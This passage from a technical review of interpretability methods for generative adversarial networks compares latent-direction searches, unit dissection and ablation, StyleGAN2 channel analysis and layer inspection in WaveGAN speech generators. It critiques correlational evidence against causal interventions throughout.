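The code variables of ciwGAN and fiwGAN have much more clearly defined axes, because they take only the values 0 and 1. Rotating the code (1, 1) by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 0) or (0, 1.41), neither of which is a valid code. The Q-network also has to recover each code variable separately, so the training objective refers to the individual variables, unlike a plain WaveGAN's.

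This still leaves some freedom in how the generator assigns its codes. In ciwGAN, only the pairing of variables with classes can vary. A fiwGAN with three code variables could assign eight words to its codes in 8! = 40,320 ways, and the Q-network could recover the code equally well under any of them. Only some of these assignments make a single variable correspond to a phonetic property. For example, words with [s] might get the four codes in which the first two variables differ. Neither variable would then have an average effect on [s], as in the earlier example of complete cancellation.

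The original *InfoGAN* also allows continuous codes, for which the reward is less specific. Mutual information doesn't change when a reversible function mixes the code variables, so any preference for one set of axes has to come from the form of the network that recovers the code.

Voynov and Babenko acknowledge that this kind of training can disentangle the inputs, but write that such models often generate worse and less varied images. The ordinary latent variables in a ciwGAN or fiwGAN can also still be rotated as freely as those in a plain WaveGAN.

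### Methods that search for directions

If the axes may be arbitrary, it makes sense to search for directions instead. In *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) introduced InterFaceGAN, a method that needs labels, as screening does. They generated about 500,000 faces from random vectors and used a classifier to score each one for pose, smile, age, gender and glasses. For each property they fitted a linear support vector machine, which finds a flat boundary between the vectors of faces with and without the property. They then edited a face by replacing its vector z with z + α·n, where n is the boundary's normal vector (the direction at right angles to it) and α is a chosen distance.

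The boundaries correctly classified 95.6% to 100% of 6,000 held-out faces with clear classifier scores. Across 480,000 random faces, which better represent ordinary outputs, accuracy ranged from 75.3% for age to 90.3% for pose. This shows that one direction carries much, but far from all, of the information about each property, though classifier errors could also have lowered the accuracy.

Two directions may overlap, so that making a face older also adds glasses. The overlap is the cosine of the angle between them, which is n1·n2 for directions of length 1. To change the first property without the second, Shen and colleagues subtract the shared part:

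n1 − (n1·n2)·n2

With a cosine of 0.6, the new direction keeps 80% of the original effect on the first property per unit of movement. Less remains as the cosine approaches 1, and Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) note in *InterFaceGAN* that two properties sharing the same subspace are hard to separate. In a speech network, the same subtraction could help separate the nasality of a vowel from that of the following consonant, if the labels for both are reliable.

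GANSpace finds directions without labels. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. StyleGAN2, a face generator, first converts the latent vector into a second vector of 512 numbers. Härkönen and colleagues analysed a million of these second vectors and found that the first 100 components held 85% of the variance. In a version trained on cats, keeping the first eight components fixed while varying the rest kept the pose and camera angle roughly constant. Keeping eight random directions fixed did not.

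A person still has to look at each component and decide what it does, and some components change several properties at once. One of the strongest components for faces changes both head rotation and gender. Härkönen and colleagues could often separate such effects by applying the change to only some of the layers, but WaveGAN receives its latent vector only at the first layer.

*Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs* (2020) introduces a method known as SeFa, which needs neither labels nor generated samples because it works directly on the weights. Applied to the first layer, it looks for the direction n of length 1 that changes the layer's output the most:

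maximise ‖W·n‖²

The solutions are the eigenvectors of WᵀW, which is a 100 × 100 matrix for WaveGAN. A computer can find them in a fraction of a second, compared with about an hour and a half for GANSpace on BigGAN. For a generator like WaveGAN, whose first layer is linear and whose inputs are independent with equal variances, applying GANSpace to the first layer would give the same directions as SeFa, apart from sampling error.

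These directions don't depend on the original choice of axes, because rotating the inputs rotates the solutions with them. However, a direction that greatly changes the first layer doesn't necessarily change [s]; it might mainly affect loudness. The directions are also arbitrary when their effects are nearly equal. In a first layer of this size with independent random weights, the strongest direction would change the grid only about 17% more than the weakest (calculated here), so a trained network's top directions are worth interpreting only if the difference is clearly larger.

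Voynov and Babenko's method searches for directions whose effects are easy to tell apart. It generates one image from a latent vector and a second from the same vector shifted along a candidate direction. Another network takes both images and predicts the direction and distance of the shift. Training adjusts this network and the candidate directions together, while the generator stays fixed. The candidate directions need a fixed length, because otherwise they grow until nearly every shifted image looks the same, much as the speech outputs did when one latent variable had a very large value. *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods* (2022) applies the method to medical images, on the grounds that interpretable directions need not be at right angles to one another.

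### The fitted slopes as a direction

The joint logistic regression used to screen the latent variables already gives a direction in latent space. Its 100 fitted slopes form a vector β, and dividing β by its length gives a unit vector. Like the normal vector in InterFaceGAN, this unit vector is perpendicular to a flat boundary, here the set of latent vectors for which the regression predicts a probability of one half.

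The fitted direction can be accurate even when the individual slopes are not. In the evenly spread example, the true slopes have a combined length of 3 and the errors have a combined length of about 1.2. Since the errors point in a random direction, the cosine between the fitted and true directions should be about 0.93, so moving along the fitted direction would have about 93% of the effect of moving along the true one. Using only the top seven variables would reduce the cosine to about 0.26, so ranking the variables and keeping the top few discards most of the regression's result.

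To test the direction, the researcher adds a small multiple of it to each random latent vector and labels the new outputs. In the same example, adding 0.115 to every variable would raise the share of outputs with the feature from 7% to nearly 50%, while keeping almost all the values within the training range.

A ranking also says little about how concentrated the direction is. One simple measure is the effective number of variables:

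N = (Σβ²)² / Σβ⁴

N is 1 if one variable has all the effect and 100 if every variable has the same effect. Another measure is the top variables' share of the squared length, Σβ². Locatello and colleagues describe a related disentanglement score based on the entropy of the variables' relative importance.

The result needs a comparison with a direction of random orientation, because such a direction also has a few large slopes and many small ones. The figures for a random direction and for [s] are approximations made here, using the published slopes and the estimated standard deviation of 3.8 in the predicted log-odds:

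| Direction | Effective number of variables | Share of the top seven |
|---|---|---|
| A single variable | 1 | 100% |
| Random orientation | About 34 | About 35% |
| Even spread over 100 variables | 100 | 7% |
| Fitted direction for [s] | Between 26 and 53 | About 29% |

By these measures, the fitted direction for [s] is no more concentrated than a random one. A random direction of the same length would have slopes of about 1.8 for its strongest variable and 1.2 for its seventh, while those in the [s] study are 1.37 and 1.27. Tests by hand confirmed that the seven variables affect [s], but their prominence could be due to the chance orientation of the axes. The comparison depends on the standard deviation, which is estimated at 3.8. If it were 3.0, the share of the top seven would be 46%, and [s] would look more concentrated than a random direction. The exact figure can be calculated from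 the full list of slopes.

The prefix study, however, suggests that a WaveGAN can align a feature with one latent axis, since z16 stood out clearly. In a random direction, at least one variable would account for a quarter or more of the squared length only about once in 100,000 cases (calculated here). Finding the exact share for z16 would require an unpenalised fit, because the Lasso exaggerates concentration.

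Li, Tao and colleagues (2020) compared the two approaches in a generator of clothing images with 100 latent variables, in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs via Correlation Analysis*. They ranked the variables by changing each one and measuring how a classifier's score responded. They also searched for the weighted combination of all 100 that changed the score most, and selected the variables with the largest weights. The two selections overlapped by 75% on average, with a range of 40% to 100% across classes of clothing.

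Li and colleagues conclude that latent variables differ greatly in importance and that only a few are closely related to each class. But a few variables would also look important in a random direction, and both methods would find them. The overlap between the methods therefore shows that the ranking is fairly reproducible. Showing that each class depends on only a few variables would require comparing the weights with those of a random direction.

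Reports of concentration should also allow for noise in the slopes. For the evenly spread feature, sampling error alone would lower the effective number from 100 to about 65 and raise the share of the top seven from 7% to about 19%. Subtracting the squared standard error from each squared slope corrects most of the bias in the total length, but the share of the top seven also needs the split-sample check described earlier.

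The fitted direction for [s] also suggests a new test: move all the variables a short way along it and count how many outputs contain [s]. Setting the seven top variables to their favourable ends adds about 9.3 to the predicted log-odds compared with setting them to zero. By the estimates used here, moving along the full fitted direction would add the same amount while changing the variables by only about 0.14 each (root mean square). If the linear model is right, [s] should appear in about as many outputs as when Beguš set the seven variables.

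## Finding units inside the generator's layers

Screening can show that z11 affects [s], but not how the generator turns z11 into a hiss. To learn that, researchers have to examine the generator's internal units, which are the channels in its layers. A program can record each channel's values for every output, so researchers could run the same regression on them.

Such a regression is much weaker evidence for internal units. A slope for z11 estimates a causal effect because the computer draws z11 at random, but the network computes every internal unit from the same latent vector. A unit can therefore rise and fall with [s] without helping to produce it. Suppose channel A carries the value of z11, and the later layers turn A into a hiss. Channel B carries 0.8·z11 + 0.6·z3, where z3 has no effect on [s], and no later layer uses B. B's correlation with the hiss is then 80% as strong as A's,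 but removing B would not change the output.

A joint regression on A and B would give B a slope of about zero, but this remedy fails in a real generator. WaveGAN's first layer has 16,384 values. Before the layer sets negative values to zero, each value is a weighted sum of the same 100 latent variables, so about 100 of the values are enough to reproduce all the others exactly, and infinitely many sets of slopes fit the labels equally well. More generally, methods based only on correlations cannot estimate what altering a component of a model would do, as Moraffah, Karami and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning*, so the researcher has to alter the component to find out.

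### Matching units to objects

*GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) uses association to find candidate units and intervention to test them. The paper studies Progressive GANs, a family of image generators, trained on photographs of scenes such as churches, bedrooms and kitchens. A separate segmentation network labels every pixel of the generated images with an object class, such as tree or table.

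Each unit produces a small map of values, one for each position in the image. Bau and colleagues enlarge the map to the size of the image and mark the unit as active wherever its value exceeds a threshold, which they choose to make the active area as informative as possible about the object. They then compare the active area with the object's area, over many images:

IoU = (area where the unit is active and the object is present) / (area where at least one of these is true)

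IoU stands for intersection over union. If an object covers 20% of the pixels, a unit is active on 25%, and the two overlap on 15%, their union is 30% and the IoU is 15/30 = 0.5. One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, although the tables differed in colour, material and viewpoint. Of the 512 units in that layer, 31 matched tables or parts of tables.

A unit counts as a match if its IoU with the segmentation is above 0.05 and the two agree on more than 75% of pixels. For large objects, chance overlap can be enough to meet both thresholds. Two unrelated areas that each cover a tenth of the image have an expected IoU of 0.053 and agree on 82% of pixels (calculated here).

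Bau and colleagues also asked people to describe what 512 units of a living-room generator responded to. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word. The automatic method gave 154 of these a confident label, and most raters judged 149 of the labels accurate. Some of the other five labels failed because people saw only the 20 images that activated a unit most strongly. One unit seemed to respond to sofas in those images, but across 1,000 images it mostly matched ceilings.

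The matches depend strongly on the layer. In a living-room generator with 14 convolutional layers, almost no units in the first layer matched an object, but many units in layers 4 to 7 did. Units from layer 10 onwards matched materials, edges and colours. A regression on the latent variables can't show where in the network an object forms, because it uses only the generator's input and output.

### Switching units off and on

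A high IoU doesn't show that a unit produces the object, as Bau and colleagues acknowledge. They test this by setting a group of units to zero, which they call ablation, or to a high constant, which they call insertion. The constant is the unit's average value at places where the object appears. All the other units in the layer keep their values, and the later layers turn the altered values into an image. The average causal effect of the group is

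δ = E[object present after insertion] − E[object present after ablation]

where E is the average over images and positions. Dividing δ by the object's usual frequency makes rare and common objects comparable. If trees cover 30% of the tested positions after insertion and 5% after ablation, and normally cover 20%, the scaled effect is 0.25/0.20 = 1.25.

Testing one unit at a time can miss a cause. If either of two units is enough to produce a tree, switching off one leaves the tree in place, and both units appear to have no effect. Bau and colleagues found that objects tend to depend on more than one unit, so they looked for groups. But 512 units form about 4 × 10³⁵ different groups of 20. Instead of testing them, they give each unit a number α between 0 and 1 that sets how far the intervention replaces its normal value, and adjust all the α values together to minimise

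−δ + λ‖α‖

The penalty λ‖α‖ discourages using more units than necessary. The search starts from the IoU scores, which measure association, and corrects this first guess using the measured effect. The researchers then keep the 20 units with the largest α. They use 20 for every object so that results are comparable, and the number doesn't indicate how many units an object needs.

Ablating larger groups of tree units in a generator of church images removed more of the trees but left the buildings. According to *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), the generator filled the gaps with plausible walls and windows, as if they had been behind the trees.

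In conference rooms, ablating 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on which units were chosen. Tables and chairs became smaller or sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when the generator has learned that the scene always contains it. Alternatively, more than 20 units may contribute to such objects. In one living-room generator, 65 units matched sofas. Repeating the ablation with 40 or 80 units would help distinguish these explanations.

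The clearest numbers come from units that produce visible flaws. A person can find 20 of them among 512 in about ten minutes by looking at the images that activate each unit most. Bau and colleagues ablated these 20 units and measured the Fréchet Inception distance, which is lower when generated images are statistically closer to real ones:

| Images | Fréchet Inception distance | Preferred to the original by human judges |
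|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.16 | |
| 20 flaw-producing units ablated | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random units ablated | 43.17 | 49.9% |

The random units serve as a control, showing that ablating just any 20 units doesn't produce the improvement. However, the comparison used images that strongly activated the flawed units, so the average improvement over all images would be smaller. A later summary, *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), gives different figures for the same comparison, with the distance falling from 52.87 to 32.11, but the conclusion is the same.

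### Why a door won't appear in the sky

Insertion also shows that a unit's effect depends on its surroundings. Bau and colleagues took 20 units that produce doors in a church generator and set them to the same high values at one position in layer 4. On a building, this could produce a door whose size, orientation and material matched the wall. It worked best where there was already a window or visible brickwork. In the sky or on a tree, it produced no door.

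Bau and colleagues measured how much each later layer changed to see where the effect disappeared. The disturbance increased until layer 12 at all the positions they tested, but the final layers changed more when the position was on or near a building than when it was near trees or sky. The later layers therefore combine the door signal with information about its surroundings and can suppress it. They list how this suppression works as an open question.

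A regression on latent variables would give only each variable's average effect on doors. It might show that a variable produces doors less often than expected, but it couldn't distinguish a weak signal in layer 4 from a strong one that later layers suppress.

The same dependence limits what we can conclude from an intervention. The inserted values may form a combination that the latent vector never produces, such as a strong door signal in the middle of a clear sky. The result then shows how the later layers respond to an unusual input, much as setting z11 to −25 does.

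### Single channels in StyleGAN2

StyleGAN2 makes it easy to adjust individual channels. It converts the latent vector into a second vector and uses that to compute a style parameter for each channel, which scales the channel up or down. A network that produces 1,024 by 1,024 pixel images has 9,088 style parameters. Of these, 6,048 act on the channels that form the image, and the rest act on the conversion to colour.

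Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, compared three places in a face generator where one could look for controls. They generated 500,000 faces, scored them with classifiers for attributes such as smiling or grey hair, and predicted the attributes from the numbers at each stage. Disentanglement is high if each number predicts only one attribute, and completeness is high if one number is enough to predict each attribute. Both have a maximum of 1:

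| Numbers used | Disentanglement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Latent vector | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Second vector | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Style parameters | 0.75 | 0.87 |

Single latent variables in this generator are therefore poor candidates for controls. The rotation argument shows that the normally distributed inputs have no preferred axes. The channels do have them, because the network applies its nonlinear step to each channel separately, and a rotation that mixed the channels would change the result. In a related explanation, Wu and colleagues say the second vector scores low because each of its numbers affects the style parameters of entire layers, while a style parameter acts on one channel.

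To find the channels for an attribute, Wu and colleagues collect faces that clearly have it and compare their style parameters with those of all generated faces. For each face and channel, they calculate

d = (s − μ)/σ

where s is the style parameter, and μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation over all generated faces. They rank the channels by the absolute average of d among the chosen faces, divided by its standard deviation among those faces. A channel that averages 2 with a spread of 0.5 scores 4, and one that averages 1 with a spread of 1 scores 1. A high score means that the chosen faces consistently differ from the rest in that channel.

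This score measures association, so it has the weakness described at the start of this section. Grey hair, wrinkles and glasses are more common in older faces, so a channel that adds wrinkles can score highly for grey hair. Wu and colleagues dealt with this by changing each of the top 30 channels and looking at the images. For 16 of 26 attributes, they found at least one channel that controlled the attribute without obvious side effects. For 14 of those 16, the top-ranked channel was such a channel.

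For the other ten attributes, including "young" and "chubby", they found no such channel. They did find separate channels for wrinkles, glasses and grey hair, so changing a face's apparent age requires adjusting several channels at once.

Even in the successful cases, channels and labels don't correspond one-to-one. The same channel controls both black and blond hair, and three of the eight channels that affect a fringe are also among the four that affect a receding hairline. The generator may not represent hairstyles in the categories people use to label them.

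Wu and colleagues also introduce a measure of side effects called Attribute Dependency. They start with faces that have little or none of the target attribute and adjust the channel until a classifier's score for that attribute has changed by a fixed amount. Without this fixed amount, a method could appear to have few side effects simply because it barely changed the face. They then measure how much the scores for the other attributes have changed, in standard deviations, and average the results. For gender, grey hair and lipstick, single channels had smaller side effects than the directions found by GANSpace or InterFaceGAN.

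The classifiers also introduce errors. The lipstick classifier, for example, may fail to detect lipstick on a man's face. Wu and colleagues therefore use changes in the classifier's score instead of its yes-or-no output, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. They also measure how much the scores vary when only fine details of hair and background change, as a baseline for the classifiers' noise.

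In their other search method, Wu and colleagues calculate how strongly every pixel would respond to a tiny change in each channel's style parameter, with the other parameters fixed. If the response falls mainly within the same region, such as the mouth, in most images, the channel controls something in that region. Without using any association between channels and labels, they found 1,871 such channels in the face generator, including one for arched eyebrows and one for bushy eyebrows that the ranking had missed.

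### Reading the first layer's weights

Šegedin and Beguš examine a speech generator without labelling a large sample of outputs. They trained their ciwGAN on 5,803 recordings of nine words. It has nine code variables and 91 ordinary latent variables, which they call noise variables. They compare these variables using each one's weight matrix in the first layer.

They first averaged the absolute weights in each matrix. The averages were higher for the code variables than for the noise variables, as they had predicted from the training objective. But part of the difference may arise because the code variables vary less. Each code variable is 1 in about a ninth of outputs and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 0.099, compared with 0.333 for a noise variable. Its weights would have to be about 1.8 times as large as a noise variable's to cause the same variation in the first layer (this report's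 calculation).

Average weights can suggest which variables to examine first, but not which property each one controls.

Šegedin and Beguš then fed each matrix into the later layers by itself, as if it were the output of the first layer. Each of the nine code matrices produced its own recognisable word. They did the same for the nine noise variables with the largest average weights, and none produced anything like a word.

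These results show that a code variable's weights are enough to specify a word, which a regression on labelled outputs cannot establish. The comparison with the noise variables is less fair than it seems, because a code matrix alone is close to a normal input for the later layers, while a noise matrix alone is not. Noise variables average zero, so the average first-layer signal for a word is that word's code matrix plus the constant term. A noise variable could lengthen a vowel or sharpen an [s] and still produce no word by itself. It would be better to test a noise variable by adding its matrix to a code matrix in one run and subtracting it in another.

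The weights also contain information about individual sounds. Each matrix has one column per time step. For 12 vowels in the nine words, Šegedin and Beguš picked the column that produced only the vowel when they fed in that column alone. Columns for high vowels, such as the [i] at the end of *greasy*, were mostly more similar to one another than to columns for low vowels. Since the codes stand for whole words, a regression on the code variables would not have revealed this similarity.

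A column's effect depends on its neighbours, though. Three consecutive copies of the column for the vowel of *suit* produced an [s] followed by a vowel. Every mixture of that column with the one for the final vowel of *greasy* did the same. In both words an [s] comes directly before the vowel, and the vowel columns seem to contain some of the information for that [s].

To locate that information, Šegedin and Beguš took three copies of the *greasy* column and kept only 64 of the 1,024 channels at a time, setting the rest to zero. Some groups of channels produced only a vowel, some only a hiss, and some both. This shows which groups are sufficient to produce a sound. Testing whether a group is necessary would require zeroing it while keeping the others. Because several groups produce similar sounds, removing any one of them might make little difference.

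### Bypassing the first layer

The generator might have learned which sounds go together only within its training words, or its later layers might have learned a more general pattern. *A Technique for Isolating Lexically-Independent Phonetic Dependencies in Generative CNNs*, by Šegedin, tries to distinguish these possibilities. The method removes the first layer, which places sounds in word-like sequences, and feeds random numbers directly into the convolutional layers. These layers apply the same filters at every time step, so they are not tied to particular positions in a word.

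Šegedin trained ciwGANs on two sets of six words, with 300 synthetic recordings of each word. In one set, which included *scope*, *gasp* and *whisky*, [s] never came directly before a vowel. The other set replaced three of the words with *bossy*, *sap* and *six*, where [s] does come directly before a vowel. If the convolutional layers themselves had learned the restriction, the network trained on the restricted set should produce a longer gap between [s] and the next vowel than the other network, even with random inputs.

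With the usual 1,024 channels in the first layer, feeding random inputs to the convolutional layers produced almost no recognisable speech. The technique worked only after Šegedin trained new networks with eight channels. The number of dimensions helps explain why. The outputs of a first layer with 100 inputs span at most 100 dimensions, which is under 1% of the 16,384 dimensions with 1,024 channels but up to 78% of the 128 with eight (calculated here). With eight channels, random numbers are therefore much more likely to resemble what the convolutional layers received in training.

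In the eight-channel networks, the restriction in the training data lengthened the gap by about 21 milliseconds. Bypassing the first layer didn't significantly change this effect, which Šegedin takes as evidence that the convolutional layers enforce the restriction. The evidence is suggestive but imprecise. Bypassing the layer reduced the effect by an estimated 7.6 milliseconds, with a standard error of about 6, so the data can't rule out that most of the effect disappears without the first layer. Šegedin also measured all the gaps himself. Still, the method can help identify which part of the network enforces a pattern, which a regression from latent variables to sounds can't do because it treats all the layers as one.

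### Averaging the layers

Beguš and Zhou use a simpler way to examine the later layers of a WaveGAN. After a layer sets negative values to zero, they average all its channels at each time step. This reduces hundreds of channels to a single curve, which they can plot and measure like a sound wave.

They applied the method to 30 outputs of the ciwGAN from the reduplication study and compared the curve for each layer with the final sound. The correlations for loudness and pitch were as follows, with the frequency limits calculated here:

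| Layer | Time steps | Highest frequency the curve can trace | Loudness | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 31 Hz | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| 2 | 256 | 125 Hz | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 500 Hz | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 2,000 Hz | 0.82 | 0.55 |

The rough outline of loudness is present in the first layer, while pitch appears only from the third. This is partly due to the architecture, because a curve needs at least two points per cycle to trace a vibration. Layer 1 has too few points to trace the pitch of any voice, and layer 2 has too few for many voices. Beguš and Zhou note that these layers could still carry information about pitch in a more abstract form, which the averaged curve would not show.

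They also trained a deeper WaveGAN, with nine intermediate layers, on about 560,000 recordings of 508 words. The correlation for pitch was 0.85 in the last of these layers, 0.73 in the one before it, and 0.25 and 0.15 in the two before that. Pitch therefore appears late in the deeper network too, as it did in the small one.

To connect the layers with a latent variable, Beguš and Zhou moved z11 in the [s] network from 5 to −15 and kept the other 99 variables fixed. In the first layer, four points on the averaged curve rose as z11 fell. In the second and third layers, the rise spread out to match the timing of the hiss. By the fourth layer, the hiss, the silence of the stop and the vowel were distinct. Regression can link z11 to [s] but can't show these intermediate steps.

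Beguš and Zhou correctly describe the link between z11 and the changes in each layer as causal, because they set z11 themselves. But they only observed the layers, so their experiment doesn't show that the four points in the first layer produce the hiss. Changing z11 could raise those points and produce the hiss through other changes. Averaging across channels can also hide changes that matter, since the curve stays flat if one channel rises by 5 and another falls by 5. Most of the range they used for z11 lies far outside the training range, so the steps may look different in ordinary outputs.

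Individual channels were harder to interpret. Beguš and Zhou call them "highly sporadic", because the same channel could correspond to different properties in different outputs. They generated 500 outputs with z11 at −15 and 500 with z11 at 15, and divided the fourth layer's channels in two, grouping those with similar average activity. One group was active mainly during the hiss, and the other throughout the sequence. They had set the number of groups in advance, so only the difference in timing may be a finding. They apply the same averaging to the Q-network in *Interpreting intermediate convolutional layers in unsupervised acoustic word classification* (2022), and use additive models to test whether the curves differ between words.

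The interventions from the image studies could test the role of the hiss channels. Moving z11 from 1 to −1 should raise the rate of [s] from about 3% to 12%. The researcher would repeat this on the same latent vectors while holding the hiss channels at the values they had when z11 was 1. If the rate stayed at 3%, the effect of z11 would pass through those channels. If it still reached 12%, the channels would only accompany the hiss. A rate of 6% would mean that about two thirds of the increase depends on them. As a control, the researcher would hold an equal number of randomly chosen channels fixed.
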